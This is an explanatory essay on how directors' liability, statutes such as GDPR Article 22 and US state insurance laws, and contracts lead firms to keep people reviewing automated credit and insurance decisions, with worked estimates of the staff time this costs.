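# How legal liability and contracts keep humans supervising automated decisions, and what that costs in productivity

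## Automated decisions and the people who answer for them

An automated decision is one that software determines about a person, a customer or a transaction, even if a person signs it off. Banks, insurers and employers make many such decisions, and many of these organizations could let the software run alone. Often they instead keep people to approve the results, watch for trouble or hear complaints. Human supervision is any arrangement in which people can check, correct or stop automated decisions. It takes time and adds wage costs, and companies keep it partly because someone has to be legally responsible when a decision goes wrong.

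A lender might use software that can approve or refuse a loan in seconds. Under company policy, approvals go out immediately, but an employee reads the file for every refusal and either confirms the refusal or overrides it, which means replacing the system's output with another decision. The applicant waits until the next day, and the lender pays someone to review work the software has already done.

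Part of the American mortgage market works similarly. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), an agency of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures home loans that private lenders make, and lenders must put almost every application through its scoring algorithm. According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*, the algorithm returns either "Accept" or "Refer". The FHA will insure an accepted loan without a manual underwriting review, except in some cases that its handbook sends back to a person. A human underwriter must work through any referred application. Under an older FHA user guide, lenders may not deny a borrower solely because of the score, but no underwriter needs to review the credit side of an accepted file. An underwriter must still assess the appraisal of the house, even for accepted loans.

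Lenders have an obvious reason to treat refusals differently from approvals, because an applicant who is wrongly refused has a grievance and often a legal right to pursue it. An applicant who is wrongly approved rarely complains at the time, and much of the loss falls on the lender or its insurer. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), counts the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a decision with significant effects on a person, which brings extra legal duties. In Germany, Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company 492,000 euros after its software turned down credit card applications from customers with good credit ratings and the company did not properly explain the refusals when those customers asked,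 according to the commissioner's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). A better explanation of the software's reasons might have prevented that fine without any human review of the applications. Legal liability therefore gives a company a reason to address its refusals, but not necessarily by having a person review them.

### Forms of supervision

A policy's cost depends mostly on how many decisions a person must review. Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications a day, its software would refuse 300 of them, and an employee needs ten minutes for each file. The main forms of supervision would then take roughly the following staff time.

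| Form of supervision | What a person does | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review ("human in the loop") | Approves or rejects each decision before it takes effect | 167 hours |
| Review of exceptions | Decides only the files that a rule singles out, here the 300 refusals | 50 hours |
| Monitoring ("human on the loop") | Watches the system's overall behaviour and steps in when needed | 8 hours, for one analyst |
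| Review on appeal | Looks at a decision again after the applicant objects | 2.5 hours, if 15 applicants object |
| None | Nothing | 0 |

The order can change, since handling a wave of appeals may well cost more than a day of an analyst's work. But the time spent on case-by-case review grows with every application, whereas one analyst can monitor the figures for 1,000 decisions or 10,000.

Phrases like "human in the loop" are common but rather vague. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) instead distinguish types of oversight by the person's causal role. Under case-by-case review, no decision comes out without the person's contribution. Under monitoring, decisions come out by default, and the person can stop or redirect them. Baum and Laux place the dividing line between levels five and six of a well-known scale of automation. At level five the computer acts if the human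 approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. A reviewer who falls asleep therefore halts every decision at level five but lets every decision through at level six. The lender in the example requires a person's contribution for refusals but has no human oversight of approvals, so there is no single answer to whether it keeps a human in the loop.

A gate also doesn't guarantee oversight. An employee who clicks "confirm" on every refusal without reading the file is fully in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, but oversees nothing. Oversight also depends on what the employee has the power to do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a person who can only stop the process, one who makes the final choice, and one who contributes repeatedly along the way. At the lender, the first could hold a refusal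 back, the second could decide the application on the file as it stands, and the third could ring the applicant for a missing payslip before running the score again. All three might appear in a policy document as "human review", though they take very different amounts of staff time.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares what companies get when they pay for different forms of human oversight. Having a person approve each decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow, and reviewers start approving without proper checks as volume rises. Monitoring keeps the process fast but relies on people staying vigilant, which they do less well over time. Some companies only set objectives and review aggregate results (people "over the loop"), which scales well but means that harm to an individual is discovered late. The paper recommends combining these forms according to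 the stakes, with a person approving decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable customers. Approving every action is inherently impossible with AI agents, meaning software that plans and acts across a long task.

Legal categories do not match this list, which can surprise a company. Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated when no person has played a meaningful part in making it. The ICO, the regulator, reads this to mean that a trained person with authority to change the outcome must consider every decision before it applies to anyone. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. One of the ICO's examples is a bank whose software sets credit limits and whose staff look at a case only if the customer challenges it. The ICO treats those decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement. On this view, a decision is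 still solely automated if people only monitor the system or review decisions on appeal, and review of exceptions changes that only for the files a person actually sees. A British lender may still decide by software alone, subject to restrictions and safeguards.

### Who sets the policy and who takes the blame

In a large company, people at several levels share the decision to send refusals to an employee. The board of directors decides how much risk the company will accept. A board committee, often the risk committee, examines the larger systems and their operating limits. Executives turn this into a written policy with a budget and a headcount, and line managers decide how many files each reviewer handles per hour.

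Blame is divided in a similar way, though less neatly. Directors risk liability if the company had no working system for reporting its main risks, or if they ignored what was reported. Committee members, who are usually directors, may have to explain why they approved an automated system without asking how it fails. An executive answers for a part of the business, a line manager for letting the queue grow too long for anyone to read the files, and a reviewer for the decision on a particular loan.

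Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named individuals in financial firms answerable for defined areas of the business. In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. The FCA's David Geale had already said that individuals in these firms were "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers, according to a parliamentary report quoted by Aveni, a software vendor.

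It is less clear what these individuals must do to avoid blame. The House of Commons Treasury Committee published the report on 20 January 2026, according to the law firm Linklaters. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, notes that the committee wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year what level of assurance it expects from senior managers. In October the regulator published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. A lawyer writing in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) thinks the examples reveal little about what the FCA expects. This uncertainty plausibly favours the most visible safeguard, because an executive who expects blame, without knowing exactly what for, can at least show a regulator that somebody read each file.

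Accountability inside firms is also shared among many people. The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers 118 firms and asked those using or planning to use AI who is accountable for it. Of these, 72% named executive leadership, 64% named developers and data science teams, and 57% named business users. Most named three or more accountable people or bodies. When so many people share responsibility for a system, the employee whose name is on the file is the easiest to identify. Chiodo and colleagues warn against scapegoating such reviewers for failures outside their control. They use an older term for the reviewer's position, the "moral crumple zone", because the reviewer takes the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash, while the system stays in place.

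### Overseeing a system and reviewing a decision

Board oversight is the directors' duty to see that the company has working systems for reporting and controlling its main risks. A director can perform this duty well without reading any loan files.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the supervision of an AI system into at least three layers and illustrates them with examples from a hospital. In real time, a radiologist corrects an error in the AI-generated report on one patient. At the systemic layer, a designer watches for drift, meaning changes in the model's performance over time, and eventually retrains it. At the compliance layer, an officer uses reports from patients to insist on retraining. The people at each layer need different information and different powers. Directors are further removed from the system, and their job is to see that such layers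 exist and that bad news from them reaches the boardroom.

A company can have board oversight without human review of individual decisions, or human review without board oversight. A board that has never received a report on error rates is failing at oversight even if an employee reads every refusal. Directors who see approval rates, complaints and test results each quarter, and act on them, may be doing their duty even if the company has no reviewers, though a statute might separately require reviewers.

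Public discussion confuses different kinds of human supervision, partly because the same terms are used for all of them. "Oversight" describes both what directors do and what a radiologist does. "Human in the loop" is worse because it merges several traditions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where human responses help to train the model. Baum and Laux point out that it covers both an annotator labelling training examples and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

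European law adds to the confusion. Lawyers widely read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, on decisions "based solely on automated processing", as requiring a person in the chain of decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, which Baum and Laux take to be a job for someone outside that chain. They think a well-prepared monitor may protect people better than a perfunctory sign-off. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision because most regulators still think of it that way, though they call the definition misleading. So a reader who hears that senior managers remain responsible for AI can easily conclude that someone must check every output, even though that responsibility alone does not imply it.

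### Why companies keep people, and at what price

Legal pressure to keep people comes from four sources.

- Directors' liability: shareholders or regulators may pursue directors personally over failures of oversight, so directors have reason to want supervision that they can point to.
- Statute: some laws restrict decisions by software alone or attach extra duties to them, and adding a person can take a company outside those rules.
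- Contract: the vendor, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it to make decisions, settle between them who bears which losses, and the terms may leave the deployer to check the output.
- Insurance: an insurer can ask how a company supervises its systems before it offers cover, and can refuse to cover some of the losses.

Crootof and colleagues also find that some laws discourage or even prohibit having a human in the loop.

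Companies also have their own reasons to keep people supervising automated decisions, since software makes mistakes and few firms trust a new system at once. In the interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a participant from the energy industry wanted people in the loop at the start and expected to remove them gradually as confidence grew. The same study includes a defence case in which national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, so people would have to stay involved however much confidence the system earned. A good test of whether the law is what keeps reviewers in place is whether they stay once the system has proved reliable.

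Another reason is poor data, since a score computed from a mistaken credit report is itself mistaken, and the applicant may have no chance to correct it. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* raises this concern about mortgage scoring, but also the opposite concern that overrides and second reviews bring back the subjective judgement scoring was supposed to remove. Customers' worries are a further reason. Some 91% of British adults worry about computers making important decisions about them without human involvement, according to a government survey in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). One British lender promotes its use of staff in *Why we still use humans (not computers) to make lending decisions* (2023), explaining that they read payslips and bank statements and can spot heavy gambling that an automated system might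 miss.

Firms have many motives for keeping a human reviewer, so a reviewer's presence is weak evidence of the law's influence. Only 2% of AI uses in the Bank of England and FCA survey involved fully autonomous decisions, but lenders vary a great deal in how far they automate, despite evidence that automation raises their profits. Khoei treats this variation as a puzzle. Statutes alone are unlikely to explain it, because lenders in the same market work under much the same ones.

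A measurement would have to separate the supervision caused by legal or contractual pressure from the supervision a firm would choose anyway. Suppose that employees at the lender with 1,000 applications a day would need thirty minutes per application without software, or 500 hours a day. Those 500 hours are the gross gain, the time or money that automation saves before supervision is subtracted. Reading the 300 refusals takes 50 hours, which leaves a net gain of 450 hours. Without legal or contractual pressure, the lender might still have someone read the 120 refusals closest to the cut-off, where the software errs most often, and that would take 20 hours. The other 30 hours, 6% of the gross gain, are the offset attributable to law, meaning the share of the gain lost to supervision beyond what the firm would choose without that pressure.

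The 50 hours appear on a timesheet, but the 20 hours have to be estimated because they are for a hypothetical case in which nobody could sue, fine or refuse to insure the lender. Any estimate of the law's effect depends on working out what would happen in that case. The questions are how much of automation's gain companies give up in this way, and whether the people they keep because of the law improve the decisions.

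## What directors can be held personally liable for

Directors of large American companies are usually subject to Delaware corporate law, wherever their companies do business. Roughly two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank. Delaware law is therefore the natural starting point for assessing how much personal liability directors risk by letting software make decisions.

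*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, sets out the two main duties that directors owe a Delaware company. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and think before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act honestly in the company's interest instead of their own, and Delaware courts treat good faith as part of it. A director who breaches either duty can in principle owe damages personally, although insurance often pays. In practice, the consequences of breaching each duty are very different, so it matters which one a failure of supervision falls under.

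When directors harm a company, the legal claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder who sues does so on its behalf (a "derivative" suit), and any damages go to the company. Before suing, the shareholder must normally ask the board to bring the claim. Courts excuse this step only if at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially, for example because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. A shareholder therefore needs a credible case against individual directors, based on specific facts, before anyone testifies.

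### Careless decisions

The business judgment rule applies when a board decides to let software settle insurance claims. Courts presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, a judge will not ask whether the decision was wise. In April 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, upheld a board's dismissal of a chief executive who had proved to be a good operator. It was enough for the court that the directors had rationally concluded that his resistance to their oversight threatened the company.

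The presumption fails if directors were grossly negligent in informing themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) the Delaware Supreme Court held directors personally liable on that ground, and companies then found it harder to recruit directors. The state legislature responded with section 102(b)(7) of its corporation law, which lets a company adopt a charter clause removing its directors' liability for damages. Delaware companies routinely adopt such clauses. Under the statute's wording, reproduced in Stradley Ronon's *Director and Officer Protections*, a charter cannot excuse breaches of loyalty, acts "not in good faith", intentional misconduct or knowing violations of law.

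Suppose a board approves automated claims handling after a ten-minute presentation with no test results. That may well be grossly negligent, but if the charter has the usual clause, shareholders cannot recover damages from the directors. Since 2022 a charter can also protect senior officers, but only in suits that shareholders bring for their own losses, not in derivative suits, which they bring on the company's behalf. The executive who runs the claims department could therefore still owe the company damages for the same carelessness.

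### Failures of oversight

The charter clause would defeat nearly every claim that directors failed to supervise if courts always treated that failure as carelessness. The exception began with *Caremark* (1996), in which Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reasonable information and reporting system. He also called the resulting claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

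*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) gave the Caremark claim its present form. A shareholder can win in either of two ways:

1. The directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls.
2. They set up a system but consciously failed to monitor it, or ignored the warnings ("red flags") that it produced.

In *Stone* the Delaware Supreme Court also treated this duty as part of the duty of loyalty. A director who knowingly fails to do the job acts in bad faith, which breaches the duty of loyalty. The claim then falls within the exceptions to section 102(b)(7), so the charter clause is no defence.

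To escape the clause, a shareholder must show bad faith under either branch. Gross negligence is not enough, even though in Delaware corporate law it already means something close to recklessness. In a recent suit against Boeing's directors, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, the judge said that directors must know they are not discharging their obligations (Zurn, 2026).

Later cases made the first branch stricter for boards. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell that killed three people. The board had no committee responsible for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed, although the shareholders had not shown that directors had received and ignored a specific warning. A board cannot rely on whatever managers choose to report about a "mission critical" risk,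 meaning one central to the company's business or legal compliance.

In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to the first suit against Boeing's directors, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. The board had no committee for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. It had also failed to act after the first crash, so the second branch applied too. The case settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to create a board safety committee that would receive its own regular reports.

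*McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty of oversight to officers, within their own areas. Meson reads the case to mean that a chief compliance officer might breach the duty by certifying that a monitoring programme exists without checking that it works. Lawyers still debate the extension, but it matters for automated decisions because an officer usually sees the error figures long before the board does.

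In a 2025 ruling about a company called Teligent, the claim under the first branch survived and the claim under the second failed, for much the same reason. Bonadurer (2026), in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*, describes how the first survived because management had decided whether and when to report compliance matters to the board. The US drug regulator had sent warning letters, but the directors had not been properly informed and did not seem to have understood how serious the letters were. The second claim failed because it is difficult for directors to consciously ignore a problem in those circumstances. Directors who arrange not to be told about problems therefore have a defence to the second claim, but they also supply evidence for the first.

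### What a board can delegate

No insurer's board could decide thousands of claims itself, and the law does not require it to. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code (*§ 141. Board of directors*) requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" allow directors to delegate the work, but they cannot give up the direction itself, which would be what lawyers call abdication. A board would come close to that if it signed over its claims policy to a vendor and kept no right to change or stop the system, but probably not if it let software apply a policy that the board could revise at its next meeting.

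Under section 141(e), directors are also "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers and outside experts (quoted in Uebler, 2010). The reliance must be reasonable (*DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, H2O open casebook, 2023), but directors need not verify every detail.

Software fits this scheme a little awkwardly because an algorithm is neither an officer nor an expert. A board would more naturally rely on the executive who reports on the system, or on an outside firm that tested it. Matera argues in *Algorithmic Oversight* that directors may still rely on officers, experts or vendors if they are informed and reconsider that reliance from time to time. On that view, a test report from the system's launch will not protect a board indefinitely, particularly if the vendor has since replaced the model.

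### An insurer that automates its claims

Suppose an insurer's board approves software that will pay or refuse every claim with no employee involved. In tests the software wrongly refused 2% of valid claims, about as many as the staff did. The directors read the results, ask questions and arrange for the risk committee to get a quarterly report on errors and complaints. The business judgment rule protects that decision, even if it turns out badly.

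Three months later an update raises the error rate to 6%, and nobody notices. Policyholders are losing money and may sue the company. Matera writes that a board "cannot consciously disregard a signal that never appears." The directors have a working system and know of no problem, so they are not yet exposed to personal liability.

The outcome could be different if the board had arranged no reports at all. Claims handling is central to an insurer's business and heavily regulated, so a court could well treat it as mission critical and apply the first branch from the start. Meson argues more broadly that directors' personal exposure begins before a company switches on an AI tool. That seems right about the duty, since directors should arrange their reports before launch, but it overstates the liability. Even a poor reporting system would count as an attempt, and a shareholder would still need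 a loss to sue over.

In the sixth month, an analyst tells the head of claims that the software is refusing claims in breach of state insurance rules. If the head of claims hides the report, he or she becomes exposed to personal liability, while the directors still don't know about the breach.

In the ninth month the report reaches the risk committee. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), such a report must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company, and relate closely to the harm that follows, to count as a red flag. This report meets both conditions, but receiving it is not a breach. The directors might suspend the software, order a repair by a fixed date or send all refusals to employees for a while. Courts would presume that they chose in good faith, even if a repair they ordered failed.

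Directors risk personal liability once they understand the report and knowingly let the matter drop, though no rule sets a date for when that happens. Failing to discuss the report at one crowded meeting would probably not be enough, because courts look for a "sustained or systematic failure". If, by the twelfth month, a second report has shown the same violations and the minutes record no discussion of either report, a shareholder would have the beginnings of a claim.

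If the software had instead overpaid claims by $50 million, the loss to shareholders might be larger, but the directors would be much safer from personal liability. Delaware courts separate the risk of breaking the law from ordinary business risk, and Zurn quotes an earlier ruling that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. The lender in the previous section had commercial reasons to check refusals more closely than approvals. Its directors would also have a personal reason to do so, at least where wrongful refusals break the law.

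Some warnings are harder to recognise. If the insurer's error report shows a steady 2% every quarter while complaints triple, the most likely explanation may be that the report is faulty. Matera suggests that courts could treat such signs as red flags too, including an alert count that stays level for no clear reason or a gap between the system's figures and whistleblowers' accounts. No court has yet tested the idea in a case involving an AI system.

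### Whether a person must review each decision

These duties don't require a person to review each decision. The second Boeing suit is good evidence of this, because it concerned a missing human check. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts during a repair at the factory and never replaced them. They closed the plug without a quality inspection and without recording that they had opened it. Zurn dismissed the claims against the directors after considering what reports the board had received and how it had responded. If directors aren't personally liable for a skipped aircraft inspection, they probably wouldn't be liable merely because nobody inspected each insurance claim.

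*Red Flags Everywhere!*, by the law firm Morrison & Foerster, recommends that directors obtain an inventory of the company's AI uses, name an executive responsible for the risk, and define which incidents must be reported to the board. It also recommends regular reports on error rates, bias tests and complaints, as well as minutes showing that directors asked questions. The list does not include having a person approve every output, even though the firm sells this kind of advice and has little reason to understate what boards need.

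Under Delaware law, directors breach the duty of loyalty if they knowingly cause the company to break the law, even to increase its profits. If a statute requires a human decision-maker and the directors know that the software is running without one, they could be personally liable for allowing it to continue. The statute creates the requirement for a human reviewer, and the risk of liability gives directors a personal reason to comply.

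Some scholars think courts should expect more of boards. *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) argues that judges defer to directors on business decisions because directors, however fallible, make those decisions themselves. If directors merely adopt the output of a system they neither understand nor question, courts may have no human judgment to defer to. The paper concludes that deference is defensible only where algorithmic tools "mediate, rather than substitute for, human judgment", because the business judgment rule would otherwise protect directors who abdicate their role.

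This is an argument about what would justify the rule, and Montagnani and Passador say that they are not proposing new duties. It also doesn't lead directly to human reviewers. The insurer's directors exercised judgment when they compared the software's error rate with the staff's and decided to automate, and they exercise it again each time they read the quarterly figures. An employee who reviews an individual claim adds nothing to the board's judgment. Montagnani and Passador worry that the EU's AI Act will encourage paperwork in place of real oversight, and a reviewer who confirms every refusal could easily end up producing more of that paperwork.

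*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) argues that owners give managers discretion because nobody can write down in advance what to do in every situation. Where the right decision is computable, discretion is less valuable, and a machine can apply the rules instead. Fagan's example is software that compiles, sends out and charges for a newsletter indefinitely without supervision. Owners might even have machines do the monitoring. Fagan expects that full automation with no human oversight may eventually become efficient and common in some domains, and the duties of care and loyalty would then matter less.

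Once software outperforms people, directors could plausibly satisfy their duties without human checks on individual decisions. If employees who override the software make its decisions worse, a board that removes them after looking at the evidence is acting in good faith, though it would still need some way of learning that the software had stopped outperforming people. Fagan's argument doesn't quite establish that directors can do without human checks, since it concerns what would be efficient and not what a court would accept from a board today. Fagan also concedes that no corporation currently eliminates managerial discretion, because circumstances change in ways that nobody foresees.

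In Matera's reading, which fits the decided cases best, AI leaves the Caremark standard unchanged and alters only the evidence directors use to show good faith. Courts will ask whether directors made a genuine effort to supervise the system they rely on, without evaluating the algorithm.

### How rarely these claims succeed

In late March 2026, thirty years after the original ruling, the Blue Bell case became the first Caremark trial to run to completion. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), written the following week, called a win for the directors highly likely, although their testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court. An earlier trial, over warnings about Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, settled on its second day, according to Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court* (2026).

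Two rulings from 2026 illustrate how hard it is to hold directors personally liable. B. Riley, a financial services firm, wrote off about $490 million on an investment tied to a businessman who was later implicated in fraud elsewhere. A shareholder argued that the board had ignored falling forecasts and debt downgrades, and cited weaknesses an auditor had found in the firm's controls. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in March. The firm had an active audit committee, outside auditors and lawyers, so the flaws in its oversight system did not amount to an utter failure to have one. It was also not enough to say that directors "should have recognized" the danger.

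The second Boeing ruling came in August. By then the board discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders alleged dozens of red flags in the resulting reports, about defective parts, reworked aircraft and poor records. Zurn found that the reports described general manufacturing risks and management's efforts to reduce them, and that many were unrelated to the missing bolts.

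This should reassure directors who fear that every quarterly report on an algorithm's errors will be used as evidence against them. The Boeing directors had many such reports, and the reports helped them. *Duty of Oversight* (Ervine, 2026) adds that good records may even prevent a suit, because shareholders can ask to see board documents before filing, and their lawyers may then lose interest.

Some claims survive a motion to dismiss, as in Teligent. In January 2026, the Court of Chancery also allowed an oversight suit over sexual misconduct to proceed against a company's directors and chief executive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026). A suit that survives dismissal can be expensive even without a judgment, as Boeing's first settlement shows. Directors may reasonably dislike a small chance of years of litigation, even if they expect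 to win.

As of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about a failure to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The nearest precedent may be the suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that suffered a major cyberattack. In 2022 the court accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company but still dismissed the case, treating protection against outside criminals as largely a business risk. The judge could envision liability for business risk only in an "extreme hypothetical". The Safra Center finds it plausible that an AI system could meet that description. That may be right, but a claim that directors knew the software was breaking a lending or insurance statute would be much easier to bring.

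### Pressure to adopt, and to exaggerate

Directors also have a duty to pursue the company's interests, and a board that refuses to automate may be neglecting them. Ahern (2026), in *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence*, treats decisions about whether, when and how to use AI as central to this duty. Boards fear falling behind competitors, and where the law puts shareholders first, automation that cuts costs is easy to justify. Ahern also argues that directors should consider the employees whose work disappears.

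The duty is a weak legal threat, though, and Ahern acknowledges that it is rarely enforced. A decision to keep fifty claims reviewers for another year is an ordinary business judgment. Shareholders can complain about it, sell their shares or vote against the directors, but they would have almost no chance of recovering the reviewers' wages. A board that keeps too many people faces pressure from the market, but one that ignores unlawful refusals may also be sued, so liability favours caution if it affects the choice at all.

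A board that is behind on AI may also be tempted to exaggerate what the company does with it, a practice known as "AI washing". Ahern lists authorising it among the cases where courts may second-guess directors. Investors can sue under federal securities law over false or misleading statements that matter to the share price, without having to prove a failure of oversight. The B. Riley litigation, which did not involve AI, shows the difference. In December 2025 a federal court let investors pursue claims against the company and its chief executive for allegedly misleading statements about the same businessman, but three months later the oversight suit in Delaware failed.

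Securities claims are also hard to win. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that investors who sued Boeing over its disclosures suffered a major setback on appeal in August 2026. An insurer should still be as careful in describing its staff as in describing its software. If it tells investors that experienced staff review every refusal, and those staff spend four seconds on each file, that statement may be misleading. An insurer that employed no reviewers and disclosed that fact would avoid this particular risk.

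### Britain and Germany

British directors face a stricter standard on paper. The Companies Act 2006 requires reasonable care, skill and diligence, so ordinary negligence can be a breach. The Act also voids any provision in a company's articles that would exempt directors from liability for that breach, so Delaware's charter clause would have no effect in Britain. Directors must also promote the company's success for its shareholders while considering employees and others. However, shareholders seldom bring derivative claims, and they need a court's permission to continue one. British bank directors probably face more risk from the financial regulator than from shareholders.

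German law has a statutory business judgment rule, but the Stock Corporation Act puts the burden on members of the management board to prove that they took proper care. It also requires them to set up a monitoring system that detects threats to the company's survival early. In 2013 a Munich court ordered a former finance director of Siemens to pay the company 15 million euros because its system for preventing bribery was inadequate, though the parties later settled. Montagnani and Passador's argument has more practical force under rules like these. The AI Act does not regulate boards directly, but a court could consider its provisions on human oversight when deciding whether a director was careful, and the company would not have to prove bad faith.

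## Laws that require or reward a human decision-maker

Directors can be personally liable if they knowingly let a company break the law, so a statute that requires a human decision-maker matters to them as well as to the company. But few statutes require one. Most laws that people cite as requiring a human in the loop either require less than that or only make things easier for a company that has one. These laws work in four ways.

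- Some laws reserve a decision for a person. Several American states do this for refusals of medical cover.
- Some require that a person can intervene, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems.
- Some give the person affected a right to human review on request, which is the approach of a Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027.
- Some apply only when no person is involved, so a company can escape them by adding a reviewer. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best known.

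For the lender in the earlier example, reading every refusal takes 50 staff hours a day, monitoring takes about 8, and review on request takes 2.5 if 15 applicants object.

Crootof and colleagues, who studied laws that require or encourage a human in the loop, complain that lawmakers rarely specify what the person is for. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, protecting the applicant's dignity, slowing the process down and taking responsibility. The role matters in practice because a person correcting errors needs time and the applicant's documents, which someone there to be accountable may not need.

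### Decisions that software may not make

Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change a patient's care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A 2025 Texas law bars firms that review treatment requests for insurers from using an automated system to make any part of the decision to refuse a request. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review any denial that rests on medical judgment, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation.

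These laws restrict only refusals, so an insurer that finds its doctors' time expensive has some reason to let the software approve borderline requests.

State insurance rules have limited reach because many large American employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and a federal law, ERISA, exempts those plans from the rules. Such plans cover most workers who get insurance through an employer.

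The EU, Britain, California and Colorado have no equivalent rule for loans. The closest may be the Federal Housing Administration's requirement that lenders not deny a borrower solely because of the agency's score, but it applies only to lenders who want the agency's mortgage insurance.

The law also requires people to fill some roles and take responsibility for the results, though software can do much of the preparation. Every director of a Delaware company must be a natural person. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company must personally certify its financial reports, and a lawyer must sign most court filings.

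### Article 22 and the value of adding a reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic loan refusal is normally such a decision. The EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition, so it applies even if the applicant never objects.

There are three exceptions. A company may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

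A European lender therefore has two ways to comply. An employee can make a real decision on every refusal, which takes the refusals outside Article 22 but requires 50 hours of work a day. Or the software can decide under an exception, with a person reviewing only the cases where applicants object, which requires 2.5 hours a day. Whether the lender needs the other 47.5 hours depends on how safely it can rely on the exception.

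Lenders take a risk when they rely on the contract or consent exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR to automate loan decisions. The contract exception requires automation to be "necessary", which European regulators interpret narrowly, asking whether a less intrusive method would do. A lender that recently employed underwriters will struggle to show that only software can assess a loan. Consent is also doubtful, because it must be freely given, and an applicant who can't otherwise get the loan has little choice. Article 22 doesn't require a human to review every refusal, but a cautious lawyer may well recommend it.

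The Court of Justice complicated this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision.

The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, applicants would have a gap in their protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't be required to.

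So a score bought from a credit bureau can fall under Article 22 even if an employee reviews it before the lender refuses credit. If the employee nearly always follows the score, the bureau has already made the decision. The bureau's legal position depends partly on how its customers' staff behave, which gives it a reason to ask lenders to weigh other evidence. The court did not specify how often a lender must depart from the score.

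### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law that would have settled the argument about what is "necessary". The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's explanation that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. This would have made the 2.5-hour option in the example much safer, so a small change in wording could have had a large effect on staffing.

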